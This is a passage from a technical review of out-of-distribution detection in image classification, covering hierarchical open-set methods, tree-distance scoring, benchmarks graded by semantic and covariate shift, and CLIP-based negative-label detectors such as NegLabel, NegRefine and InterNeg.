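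The datasets were FGVC-Aircraft (80 ID and 20 OOD classes, arranged by manufacturer, family and variant), iNaturalist19 (721 and 289 species) and SimpleHierImageNet (518 and 80 ImageNet classes). The averages in the next table weight ID and OOD images equally, and each true category equally within each group. "Thresholds" is the method of Linderman and colleagues. The last column shows the results of ProHOC's networks when given the correct depth for each image.

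| Dataset and measure | Leaves only | Thresholds | ProHOC | Correct depth supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, OOD accuracy | 0% | 14.4% | 22.7% | 67.6% |
| Aircraft, mean distance | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| iNaturalist19, OOD accuracy | 0% | 8.4% | 35.6% | 75.9% |
| iNaturalist19, mean distance | 1.54 | 1.28 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| SimpleHierImageNet, OOD accuracy | 0% | 7.8% | 30.3% | 72.5% |
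| SimpleHierImageNet, mean distance | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0.93 |

ProHOC has the best results of the three working systems, but it still finds the exact category for only about a quarter to a third of OOD images. When it is given the correct depth, that share roughly doubles or triples. This suggests that the networks usually identify the right branch for an unfamiliar object, and that the main difficulty is choosing how specific to be. ProHOC is also less accurate on ID images than a network that always chooses a leaf. On iNaturalist19, its ID accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 72.4% for that network, mainly because ProHOC often gave a broader category that contained the right species.

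The threshold method does far worse here than the 73% accuracy it reached in its original test, even though Wallin and colleagues tuned its thresholds on the test images. They tuned for distance rather than accuracy, and held out classes from many depths. Accuracy on one tree with one set of held-out classes is a poor guide to accuracy on another tree or set.

SimpleHierImageNet holds out the junco, whose true label in that tree is "oscine bird", or songbird. ProHOC's average distance on it was 0.34 edges, the lowest for any OOD category in the three datasets. Since distances are whole numbers, ProHOC must have given exactly the right answer for at least 66% of the photographs. Its average distance was much larger for some other categories, at 3.2 edges for unfamiliar cats, 3.5 for kitchen appliances and 4.2 for game equipment.

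Replacing ResNet-50 with features from DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabeled images, raised OOD accuracy on iNaturalist19 from 35.6% to 49.6%. But DINOv2 had trained on images from all three datasets, including the OOD classes, so the test no longer measured performance on classes that were new to the network.

Pyakurel and Yu (2025), in *Learning State-Based Node Representations from a Class Hierarchy*, also argue against using a separate detector at each node. They instead give each valid path through the tree a joint score, and report better detection on several datasets.

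### Using distance to predict accuracy

*LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) uses tree distance for a different purpose, to predict how accurate a model will be on sketches, artworks and other unusual images of the ImageNet classes. The paper calls these images OOD, but their classes are all familiar, so this is covariate shift and the model has no images to reject.

Their measure compares a model's wrong answer y′ with the true class y:

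D(y′, y) = f(y) − f(LCA(y, y′))

The function f measures how specific a node is. If f is depth, calling a robin an ostrich in the small tree gives D = 2 − 1 = 1, and calling it a dog gives D = 2 − 0 = 2. The researchers use information content instead of depth, which also rises as a category gets narrower. They average D over the ordinary ImageNet images that the model gets wrong.

They tested 75 models, 36 trained on ImageNet's class labels and 39 trained on images paired with text. The table shows how strongly two measurements on ImageNet correlate with accuracy on each of five other datasets, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation.

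| Test set | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mistake distance on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| ObjectNet | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Mistake distance on ImageNet predicts accuracy on the other test sets much better than ImageNet accuracy does, except on ImageNet-V2, whose images look most like the originals. Most of this advantage comes from fitting image-only and image-text models with a single line. Among models of the same kind, ImageNet accuracy is a good predictor on most of the sets. It fails across kinds because image-text models often do worse on ImageNet and better elsewhere. For example, a ResNet-50 was right on 73.3% of ImageNet and 31.6% of ObjectNet, while a CLIP model with a similar network was right on 57.9% and 39.8%. The CLIP model's mistakes on ImageNet were closer to the correct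 class, with a mistake distance of 6.33 against 6.54 for the ResNet-50.

Near-synonyms may account for part of this. If a model answers "notebook computer" for an image labelled "laptop", the answer counts as a mistake on ImageNet, but the two classes are very close in the hierarchy. A model that makes many such mistakes will have a lower accuracy and average distance. The ReImageNet results also showed that image-text models gain more than supervised ones when annotators correct ImageNet's labels. Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but someone could do so by recomputing the distances with the corrected labels.

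### Dependence on the tree

All these scores depend on the tree, and WordNet arranges things by meaning rather than appearance. Wallin and colleagues built SimpleHierImageNet because they found an earlier ImageNet tree unsuitable. The earlier tree put "laptop computer" nine edges from "computer keyboard", although every picture of an open laptop shows a keyboard. It also made analog and digital clocks siblings, although they look quite different. The researchers moved some branches, cut the number of internal nodes from 234 to 66, and dropped ten classes that they couldn't place, including "umbrella" and "thimble". Those decisions seem sensible, but they changed the score that a given mistake receives.

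Trees built for other purposes have the same problem. In the aircraft dataset, the known de Havilland planes are small, while the held-out ones are large passenger planes. ProHOC's average distance was 2.0 edges for de Havilland planes, compared with 0.5 for the Boeing 737 family, whose members look alike.

The tree can also be built from data. Shi and colleagues grouped the ImageNet classes by their image features, using each of their 75 models in turn. The correlation with ObjectNet accuracy averaged 0.93 with these trees and 0.96 with WordNet, but on ImageNet-A the figures were 0.66 and 0.84. Linderman and colleagues compared two WordNet trees with one built from a network's learned weights. When they scored images by path probability, AUROC was between 91.3% and 91.7% for all three. Neither study found a clear gain from replacing WordNet, so it seems to be a serviceable tree for photographs.

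It did worse on data where the meanings of the labels match the measurements less closely. *Hi-OSCAR* (McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues, 2025) recognises human activities from sensors worn on the body. Standing still and riding an elevator produce almost the same sensor readings, although the words have little in common. The researchers held out three activities in turn and compared several class hierarchies.

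| Source of the tree | AUROC |
|---|---|
| WordNet | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT 4.5, from the list of names | 62.4% |
| No tree | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5, from the list of names | 70.8% |
| Clustering of learned features | 77.4% |

The WordNet tree gave a worse result than no tree. Results varied by roughly ten points between runs, so small differences in this table mean little, but the gap between the WordNet tree and the learned tree is larger than that.

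Even a good tree may not reflect how much harm a mistake can do. The mushroom genus *Amanita*, which includes both the death cap and species that people eat, was one of ProHOC's easiest categories in iNaturalist19, with an average distance of 0.45 edges. If a classifier labels an unfamiliar deadly species as an edible one, the answer is one edge from the truth, the same as calling a junco a robin. A tester who cares about poisoning would have to add a separate penalty or arrange the tree by what people will do with the answer. Wallin and colleagues give an example from driving, where a car's software may treat bicycles, scooters and mopeds alike as slow-moving vehicles. "Slow-moving vehicle" is then a useful correct answer for an unfamiliar unicycle, even if the system has no class for unicycles.

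### Tests on species

Biological taxonomy is a more settled hierarchy than WordNet, and much of the recent work uses it. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) extends ProHOC to learn from unlabelled photographs of both known and unknown species. If the system can't identify which bird a photograph shows, it can still train on the label "somewhere under bird", provided the probabilities across that branch add up to more than 95%.

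Without intervention, the system gave unfamiliar species more and more specific labels as training continued, and most were wrong. Correct labels tended to come early in training and wrong ones later, so the researchers stopped adding images to a category after its first wave of additions. With 20 labelled photographs per species, the average distance on iNaturalist19 was 0.69 edges with the unlabelled photographs and 0.76 without them. Using every ID label and no unlabelled photographs gave 0.71. However, the unknown species in the test also appeared in the unlabelled photographs, so the result doesn't show how the system would treat a species absent from its training data.

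Tests on known species show that ordinary accuracy ignores how close a wrong answer is to the right one. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) reports accuracies of 37% to 44% for the exact species and 77% to 80% for the order, a much broader group. The models named the mule deer correctly only 3.1% of the time, because they confused it with another deer of the same genus. They named the aardvark correctly 17.1% of the time, but their wrong answers were scattered across unrelated animals. Scoring by tree distance would probably rank the aardvark as the worse failure, even though its accuracy is higher.

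Scoring by very broad groups can make a model look better than it is. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested BioCLIP-2, a model trained on a large collection of labelled organisms. It named the right species 54.5% of the time, and its answer fell in the right phylum 92.5% of the time. Juncos and dogs belong to the same phylum, so scoring by phylum would count "dog" as a correct answer for a junco.

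That study worked out the broader groups from the species the model named. A tester who asks for each rank separately may get inconsistent answers. *Beyond Flat Labels* (2026) points out that a model trained without regard to the hierarchy can name a species that doesn't belong to the genus it names. The two answers would then be at different distances from the truth, and the tester would have to choose which to score.

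*TerraIncognita* (2025) asks models that take both images and text to identify insects, including new species that experts have placed only in an order or family. Some models named a genus or species anyway. Others named the order and family correctly and answered "Unknown" for genus and species, as hierarchical scoring is meant to reward.

### Sub-types, broader terms and missing links

The junco is a sibling of the robin, so the correct answer for a junco image is their shared parent. A rainbow lorikeet is a kind of lorikeet, so when "lorikeet" is an ID class, its closest known ancestor is the leaf "lorikeet". That answer should have a distance of zero, and the image should count as ID. If a tester assigns every OOD image to an internal node, the true label becomes something like "parrot", and the classifier is penalized for correctly answering "lorikeet".

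The published tests mostly avoid OOD classes that are sub-types of an ID class. Lee and colleagues, in their 2018 ImageNet test, discarded every candidate class that fell under an ID class. ProHOC allows only internal nodes as OOD labels. Linderman and colleagues argue that rejection is often the wrong response to a sub-type of an ID class, but their held-out classes all came from ImageNet-1K, where no class is a sub-type of another. The good results for hierarchical scoring therefore come from tests on siblings and more distant classes, not on the sub-types that cause many near-miss labels.

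Broader labels cause a smaller error. If an image of ice cream is labelled "frozen dessert", the answer "ice cream" is scored as one edge too specific, even though it is correct.

This scoring can penalize a near-synonymous answer more than a simple right-or-wrong test does if WordNet places the two labels far apart. "Scuba diver" is a correct answer for nearly every "aqualung" image, but the two labels' closest common ancestor is near the top of the tree, so the distance between them is large. If a tester averages the distances, this one correct answer raises the average more than several real confusions between a junco and a robin.

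## Grading test images by distance from the known classes

Images of "aqualung" and "scuba diver" are close together, however far apart the two labels are in WordNet. Long and colleagues grade each test image by its distance from the ID images. They compare the usual tests to the sorites paradox. Removing one grain of sand from a heap still leaves a heap, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap, and nobody can say which grain made the difference.

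Proponents of grading by distance argue that "OOD" is vague in the same way as "heap". No exact amount of difference from the ID images makes an image OOD, so they consider any single boundary arbitrary. They therefore want a test to measure how far each image is from the ID images and to report a detector's performance at each distance. They prefer this to cleaning a test set by hand, which they consider laborious and dependent on individual judgement.

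The analogy suits some near-misses better than others. Basins and lakesides have no sharp boundary between them, but a rainbow lorikeet is definitely a lorikeet, and an elephant seal is definitely not a sea lion, however alike the photographs look. An oddly posed lorikeet may even be further from the training images than an elephant seal. Distance can show how unfamiliar an image must be before a detector reliably rejects it, but not which label is correct.

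### Separating the subject from the style

Long and colleagues wanted to measure differences in subject and style separately. They started from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP converts both into feature vectors, and a picture's vector lies close to the vector of a caption that fits it.

The method multiplies a CLIP vector f by an orthogonal matrix W, which rotates or reflects f without losing information. It then splits the result into two halves. The first is the semantic part, meant to hold what the image shows, and the second is the covariate part, meant to hold how the image looks.

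They trained W on text alone, because text is easy to edit. Each training step uses three phrases, such as "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a teapot". Training moves the semantic halves of the two dog phrases together and pushes the teapot's away. It also moves the covariate halves of the two photo phrases together and pushes the sketch's away. Because CLIP places images and text in the same space, they could then apply W to images.

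The researchers checked the split by using CLIP to classify ImageNet-1K images from the whole vector and from each half. Accuracy was 70.1% with the whole vector, 67.5% with the semantic half and 7.3% with the covariate half. The split is good but not clean, because the covariate half still does better than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. They also acknowledge that CLIP aligns text and images imperfectly.

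An image's semantic distance is then

D(x) = the smallest value of dist(s(x), s(y)) over all ID images y

where s is the semantic half and dist is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. In practice they used the tenth-nearest ID image, so that one odd picture can't decide the result. They calculated a covariate distance in the same way.

The Semantic Shift Benchmark sums distances over 1,000 classes, which hides the short distance between "rainbow lorikeet" and "lorikeet". Using the nearest images avoids this weakness. Grading images one by one also helps with broad labels. A "frozen dessert" photograph that shows ice cream should be close to the ID images, and one that shows sorbet should be somewhat further away.

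Long and colleagues divided both distances, semantic and covariate, into eight levels each and sorted 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into the resulting 64 cells. They call this benchmark IS-OOD, for "incremental shift". Some cells are nearly empty because images with unfamiliar subjects also tend to look different. Of the roughly one million images at the lowest semantic level, 91% are in the two lowest covariate levels and none is in the highest. The researchers left out cells with too few images.

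### How detectors respond to distance

They tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, using one cell at a time as the OOD set, and averaged the AUROC at each semantic level. For most detectors, the average rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. The exceptions were GradNorm, which uses the size of the gradients an image produces in the network, and RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the features before scoring.

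Two measures summarise each detector's results. Correlation measures how closely AUROC follows a straight line as the level rises, with 1 meaning a perfectly steady increase. Sensitivity is the absolute slope of the best-fitting line, in AUROC points per level. The last column of the table is sensitivity multiplied by the seven steps from level 1 to level 8.

| Detector | Correlation with semantic level | Sensitivity, points per level | Change over seven steps |
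|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.98 | 6.64 | 46 |
| MSP | 0.97 | 5.59 | 39 |
| ASH | 0.98 | 5.56 | 39 |
| ODIN | 0.97 | 5.26 | 37 |
| DICE | 0.97 | 4.52 | 32 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.98 | 3.50 | 25 |
| GradNorm | 0.91 | 1.27 | 9 |
| RankFeat | 0.78 | 0.79 | 6 |

The figure of "nearly 40" is accurate for MSP, ASH and ODIN, but the Mahalanobis score gains much less. GradNorm's AUROC rises steadily but very little, which shows why correlation isn't enough by itself.

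The two flat lines probably have different causes. RankFeat averages only 57.3% on all of ImageNet-21K, so it hardly works with this network at any distance. GradNorm averages 70.1%, slightly above MSP's 68.0%, so it must be responding to some difference between known and unknown classes. Long and colleagues suggest that both detectors may use low-level features that CLIP doesn't extract.

They treat high semantic sensitivity as a sign of a good detector, which seems doubtful because a perfect detector would score 100% at every level and have a sensitivity of zero. Their second dataset, Syn-IS, illustrates the problem. It contains 320,000 generated images in 51 styles, adding the stylistic variety that ImageNet-21K lacks. Most detectors had lower semantic sensitivity on it because they did better at the low levels, probably by picking up traces of the image generator.

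Changes in style lowered some scores and raised others. On ImageNet-21K, MSP lost about two points for each covariate level. On Syn-IS, many detectors did better as the style became stranger, apparently because they rejected images such as papercuts for their style, regardless of what they depicted.

### The lowest level

The images closest to the ID set include many animal subspecies and pairs like the bush elephant and the African elephant. The ResNet-50 gives high confidence to such images, so a low AUROC at this level is unsurprising. The low AUROC may mean that the detector is accepting new things, or that it is accepting known things that have a new label.

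A weak detector and a perfect one can have the same AUROC at level 1 if some of the supposedly new images show an ID class. Suppose the AUROC is 60%. If every image is truly new, the detector is barely better than chance. But if 80% of the images show an ID class and score like any other ID image, the AUROC for those images is 50%, and a detector that separates the remaining 20% perfectly has a total AUROC of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60%.

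Long and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the label problems by comparing all of ImageNet-21K with only its images at larger semantic shifts.

| Detector | All images | Larger shifts only |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 74.1% | 84.9% |
| ASH | 72.3% | 83.7% |
| GradNorm | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| DICE | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| MSP | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| KNN | 65.4% | 78.7% |

They present the difference as the effect of labelling, but the more distant images are also easier to reject, so the comparison can't separate the effect of labelling from that of distance. It does show that removing the close images changes how the methods rank, with GradNorm falling from ahead of DICE, MSP and KNN to behind all three.

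The higher levels may also contain ID objects. One of the researchers' examples of a bad label is an "athlete" wearing a T-shirt, because "T-shirt" is an ID class. If the athlete dominates the picture, the picture's CLIP vector may be far from those of ordinary T-shirt photographs.

Researchers could estimate the share of correct ID answers at each level by inspecting a random sample. Checking 400 images per level would give a margin of error of about five percentage points for each. This is much less work than cleaning 11.6 million images, but it requires the human judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

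### CLIP as the referee

The grading can be no more accurate than CLIP's measurements of distance. Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee", assuming that its training was broad enough to cover everything in the benchmark. They contrast their method with the C-OOD benchmark from *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), which grades each OOD class by the tested model's average confidence on images of that class. C-OOD has 11 severity levels, set by percentiles, so level 5 represents the median difficulty for that model.

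The severity levels are better set by a source other than the tested model. If the model's own confidence sets them, its performance will fall with severity almost by construction. The most severe levels will also tend to include near-misses, since a good classifier is confident about them.

CLIP can confuse the same classes as the model being tested. If neither network distinguishes a viola from a violin, CLIP will place the viola at a low distance level and the detector will accept it as a known class. The result will look like an orderly effect of distance, although it partly reflects confusion that the two networks share. CLIP is also less accurate on ImageNet-1K (70.1%) than the ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues tested (76.2%). Naming a class and judging a distance are different tasks, but the gap is a reason not to treat CLIP's distances as ground truth for these classes.

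Some evidence suggests that the choice of CLIP model matters little for coarse grading. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used CLIP to order whole datasets by distance. Three sizes of CLIP gave similar orders on three of the four distance measures, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. The fourth measure, which compares images with the names of the ID classes, was unstable. They warn that CLIP may be less reliable for fine-grained classes such as aircraft variants and flower species, where many near-misses occur. Agreement among three CLIP models can't rule out a weakness they share, so repeating the grading with a network trained without text would be a better check.

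### Near and far test sets

Most tests apply the same idea more coarsely, grading whole datasets as near or far. In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues defined near-OOD sets as having only semantic shift and far-OOD sets as also having obvious covariate shift.

For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues found that ImageNet-1K's classes were too diverse to define near-OOD and far-OOD by meaning, so they grouped the datasets by how well detectors performed on them. The two harder datasets, NINCO and the Hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, became near-OOD. The easier iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O became far-OOD. Of these three, only Textures had been in the far group before.

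Because this grouping is based on difficulty, it is unsurprising that near sets are harder. A dataset can also be hard because many of its images show ID objects, as in the Hard split, and grading by difficulty will then label that contaminated dataset "near".

OpenOOD's grades also differ from CLIP's. From the near group to the far group, GradNorm rises from 73.0% to 90.3%, and MSP only from 76.0% to 85.2%, whereas in IS-OOD MSP gained about 39 points and GradNorm nine. A likely reason is that OpenOOD's far sets come from different sources, and GradNorm responds to some property of those sources that has little to do with the images' subjects.

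The Semantic Shift Benchmark grades by tree distance, and the differences between its splits are much smaller. With a ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues measured a Max-Logit AUROC of 80.3% on the Easy split and 75.1% on the Hard one. ODIN did slightly better on the Hard split (75.3%) than on the Easy one (74.6%). On the benchmark's bird species, which *Open-Set Recognition* graded by their resemblance to known species, the gap was nine points for Max-Logit and 12 for ODIN. This fits the view that closeness to a particular class matters more than closeness to the whole label set, though the bird test also differs in other ways.

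Grading test sets only as near or far can hide differences between detectors. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight detectors were statistically tied for best on the far sets. After they split some of those sets into a middle group, one detector led on that group and two others led on the remaining far sets. For ImageNet, however, their grouping rule produced only two groups.

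A dataset's grade is also a poor guide to its individual images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the similarity scores of ImageNet images overlap substantially with those of the OOD sets traditionally used against them. It adopts OpenOOD v1.5 to avoid the known problems of those older sets, but two of them, iNaturalist and Textures, remain in that benchmark's far group. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) adds two groups to near and far: "extreme" for sets such as handwritten digits, and "synthetic" for artificial images. The added groups give more detail at the far end, where near-misses are least likely.

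Another option is to test only on images close to the known classes. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) splits closely related ImageNet labels into ID and OOD, with the dalmatian as ID and the Great Pyrenees as OOD. The two breeds are distinct, so accepting a Great Pyrenees as a dalmatian is a real mistake. The same procedure would fail if it separated near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook computer".

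### Choosing where to reject

A detector in use must accept or reject each image, so someone has to choose a threshold. The results by distance can inform that choice, but which images the system should reject depends on the aim. A cataloguer who wants bush elephants rejected needs checked labels for the level 1 images, because their distance from the ID set won't separate the species.

The results are most useful to someone who knows roughly what the system will encounter, because they can weight each level's AUROC by that level's expected share of the unfamiliar images. Suppose a detector scores 55% on close images and 95% on distant ones. If 80% of the unfamiliar images it encounters are close, its overall AUROC will be 63%, and if 20% are, it will be 87%. The same weighting works for FPR95, because its threshold depends only on the ID images.

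## Near-miss names in models that match images to text

Most of the classifiers discussed so far have a final layer with one output per ID class, so adding a class means retraining that layer. CLIP, the network that Long and colleagues used to measure distances between images, can classify without such a layer. The user puts each class name into a phrase, such as "a photo of a violin", and CLIP's text encoder converts the phrase into a feature vector. CLIP then assigns the image the name whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's own vector. The user can therefore add a class, such as violas, just by adding its name.

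Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. In *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) point out that the split between ID and OOD here depends entirely on which names the user lists, and that the test images may overlap with the model's pretraining data. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, which almost certainly included violas, so a viola is OOD for CLIP only because the user didn't list "viola".

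The wording around a name also matters. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* that these detectors are robust to image noise but very sensitive to how the user phrases the text.

### Giving the model the OOD names

Fort and colleagues tested CLIP as an OOD detector, once with only the names of the ID classes and once with the names of the OOD classes added. In the latter test, they converted the image's similarities to all the names into probabilities and used the total probability of the ID names as the score. For SVHN, an OOD set of house-number photographs, the only name they added was "number". The table shows AUROC.

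| ID set | OOD set | ID names only | OOD names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.90% | 99.95% |

Once CLIP has both lists of names, the two CIFAR tests have the same AUROC because they are the same test. If the ID names get 70% of the probability, the OOD names get the other 30%, so swapping the lists only reverses the order of the scores. CLIP is now sorting pictures into two groups of known names, which is easier than detecting classes nobody anticipated, by 25 points of AUROC in the first row.

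Fort and colleagues call the method a very weak form of outlier exposure, the practice of training a detector on known OOD examples. They suggest the method for someone who knows the names of the unwanted classes but has no pictures of them.

The extra names also give CLIP the tester's boundary between in-distribution and OOD classes, even if that boundary is a bad one. In the CIFAR tests, "truck" and "pickup truck" are on opposite lists. Similarly, if a tester adds "African bush elephant" as an OOD name, CLIP will probably reject images of bush elephants that it would otherwise have labeled "African elephant". This raises the detector's score, but a user who would have accepted "African elephant" no longer gets that correct answer.

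### Mining negative labels from WordNet

Someone who doesn't know the OOD names has to guess them. A language model can generate some, or a dictionary can supply thousands. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegLabel, which takes the nouns and adjectives in the dictionary WordNet and keeps the 10,000 furthest from the ID names as negative labels. The detector rejects an image that matches these labels too well.

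NegLabel measures the distance between names with CLIP's text encoder. For each candidate word w, it computes

d(w) = the 5th percentile of −cos(w, y) over all ID names y

and keeps the words with the largest d. Jiang and colleagues chose a percentile instead of the smallest distance so that one unusual ID name couldn't rule out a good negative label. But with 1,000 ID names, the 5th percentile ignores roughly the 50 closest ones. A sub-type of an ID class can therefore pass if that class has few relatives in the label set. ImageNet-1K has very few flower classes, so "African daisy" can be close to "daisy" and still count as far from the ID names. The summed distances in the Semantic Shift Benchmark have much the same weakness.

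The detector's score is the ID names' share of the total exponentiated similarity:

S(x) = I / (I + N)

I = the sum of exp(cos(x, y) / τ) over the ID names y

N = the same sum over the negative labels

The temperature τ is 0.01, so each extra 0.01 of similarity multiplies a name's weight by about 2.7. The scaling is needed because CLIP's similarities cover a narrow range, typically around 0.3 for a matching picture and phrase and 0.1 for a mismatched pair.

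Adding up the scores of all the ID names solves one problem with near-synonyms, because the sum doesn't fall when the score is split between "African elephant" and "tusker". In an example from Jiang and colleagues, CLIP mistakes a husky for a malamute, but the score for "malamute" still counts fully towards the ID share.

### When a negative label fits an ID image

Near-synonyms cause a different problem if one of them is among the negative labels. Suppose a photograph of a daisy has a similarity of 0.30 to "daisy" and 0.32 to the negative label "blue-eyed African daisy", and no other name comes close. Then

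S = e^30 / (e^30 + e^32) = 1 / (1 + e^2) ≈ 0.12

The ID names get only 12% of the total, and the detector rejects a daisy.

*NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) includes a real ImageNet photograph for which the error is larger. The photograph's similarity is 0.319 to "daisy", but 0.342 to "african daisy" and 0.348 to "blue-eyed african daisy". This gives the ID names a combined score of about 0.03, while the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images in one of the paper's comparisons was 0.91. Ansari, Wang and Xiong explain that CLIP tends to give specific names higher similarities than general ones, so this can happen even if the flower isn't an African daisy.

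This is the rainbow lorikeet problem in reverse. The test label is correct, but the detector makes an error because its own list contains a name that belongs under an ID class, so cleaning the OOD test set would not fix it.

Jiang and colleagues expected some negative labels to match ID images, so NegLabel divides the negative labels into groups, computes a score for each group and averages the scores. Suppose there are ten groups and a bad label cuts one group's score to 0.12. If the other nine scores are close to 1, the average would still be about 0.91. A similar bad label in a second group would lower it to about 0.82. Grouping helps less when the negative labels include several sub-types of an ID class, as they do for "daisy".

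A larger dictionary doesn't reliably improve detection. Chen and colleagues found that larger word lists add rare words that match almost no pictures, and near-synonyms that match the same pictures as the labels already chosen. Using a larger share of a given list helps at first, then hurts because the added words are closer to the ID names. Chen and colleagues instead made up broad labels such as "white creature" and "valuable item", and cut FPR95 by 7.9 percentage points compared with NegLabel. But "white creature" also describes many ID animals. In one example from *NegRefine*, the detector rejected a photograph of a leaf-shaped necklace because "pinnate-leaved item" scored 0.291 and "necklace" scored 0.289.

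### Filtering the list

NegRefine starts with the negative labels from Chen and colleagues' method, CSP, and uses a language model to remove proper nouns, then any label that is a subcategory of one of the ten ID names closest to it. Proper nouns matter because CLIP associates places with what people photograph there. One picture of a beach had a similarity of 0.315 to "costa rica" and 0.275 to "beach", although it wasn't taken in Costa Rica.

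Ansari and colleagues considered using WordNet's hierarchy to find the sub-types but found it unreliable. It puts "african daisy" beside "daisy" instead of under it, and some kinds of mushroom under "fungus" and others under "fungus-genus". Some of the language model's output is questionable too. It removed "calendula" as a kind of daisy, but calendulas are marigolds, which few people would call daisies even though they belong to the daisy family. Without that negative label, the detector is more likely to accept a marigold as a daisy.

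NegRefine also changes the score for pictures that match both an ID name and a negative label. For a photograph of a bee on a flower, CLIP gave "bee" 0.302, the negative label "tickseed sunflower" 0.319, and "bee and tickseed sunflower" 0.344. Because adding "bee" to the negative label improved the match so much, the method raises the image's ID score. The table shows how each change affected FPR95, averaged over four OOD sets.

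| Version | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| CSP, the starting point | 34.47% |
| Both filters, without joint phrases | 31.88% |
| Joint phrases, without filters | 31.70% |
| Joint phrases and proper-noun filter | 31.09% |
| Joint phrases and sub-type filter | 30.82% |
| Joint phrases and both filters | 30.12% |

Filtering out 307 sub-types helped slightly more than filtering out 1,749 proper nouns, so each sub-type was much more harmful on average. But once the joint phrases were in use, removing the sub-types lowered FPR95 by less than one point, so near-miss names explain only a small part of the detector's errors on these sets.

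These results are easier to trust than most because Ansari and colleagues chose OOD sets with low contamination. They used NINCO, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, and the images that NINCO's makers had verified and kept from older test sets. In a smaller test, they dropped the OOD class "race car" because it contained some of the same photographs as the ID class "sports car".

### Choosing negative labels with images

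NegLabel chooses its labels by comparing text with text, but its detector compares those labels with images. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, argue that the two comparisons can give different results, since CLIP is trained only to match images to text. In one of their examples, a picture of a triceratops matched the negative label "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matched "triceratops".

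InterNeg averages the feature vectors of 16 training images from each ID class. It admits a word only if the word is further from each ID class's average than that class's own name is, then keeps the 2,000 admitted words with the largest total margin. A single ID class can therefore exclude a word, which NegLabel's percentile prevents. InterNeg should exclude "African daisy" if that name fits the average daisy picture better than "daisy" does. The name of a sub-type that fits only a few of a class's pictures could still be admitted and cause the detector to reject those pictures.

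On the four OOD sets that NegLabel used (iNaturalist, Places, Textures and SUN, another collection of scenes), the new selection rule lowered the average FPR95 only from 25.40% to 24.12%. A second part of InterNeg, which adds negative labels during testing, had a larger effect. It treats images with very low scores as OOD and, for each one, searches for an artificial word that makes the phrase "a photo of [word]" match the image as closely as possible. If the result passes the same veto, it becomes another negative label. Adding this step to NegLabel's original list lowered FPR95 to 14.76%, and using both parts of InterNeg lowered it to 14.04%.

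Most of the gain therefore comes from learning about the OOD images during the test. Fort and colleagues made a similar concession in their experiment. They supplied the OOD names, whereas InterNeg derives substitutes for them from unlabelled test images.

An ID image with a low score can also become a negative label, and the detector will then reject other images like it. To prevent this, *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that pushes each learned label away from the average ID images. It also shuffles the negative labels into groups and averages the scores. Without these precautions, learning from the test images gave an average FPR95 of 44.32%, which is worse than NegLabel's fixed list. Grouping reduced it to 24.00%, shuffling to 9.87% and the penalty to 6.68%. The full method, which also replaces old labels as the OOD images change, scored 6.72%. When the four OOD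 sets arrived one after another and the method kept what it had learned, the average was 9.60%.

### Were the gains measured on contaminated test sets?

Xu and colleagues say that overlapping labels were removed by hand from the four OOD sets. The inspections reported in *In or Out?*, and a similar one of SUN by Ansari and colleagues, found ID objects in all four. The next table lists the share of images with ID objects in each set beside each method's FPR95, and the last column is calculated from the two.

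| OOD set | Images showing an ID object | NegLabel | InterNeg | TINS | Share of ID-object images that TINS rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% | at least 91% |
| SUN | 26.2% | 20.5% | 6.8% | 3.8% | at least 85% |
| Places | 59.5% | 35.6% | 27.1% | 12.7% | at least 78% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 43.6% | 21.9% | 10.1% | at least 60% |

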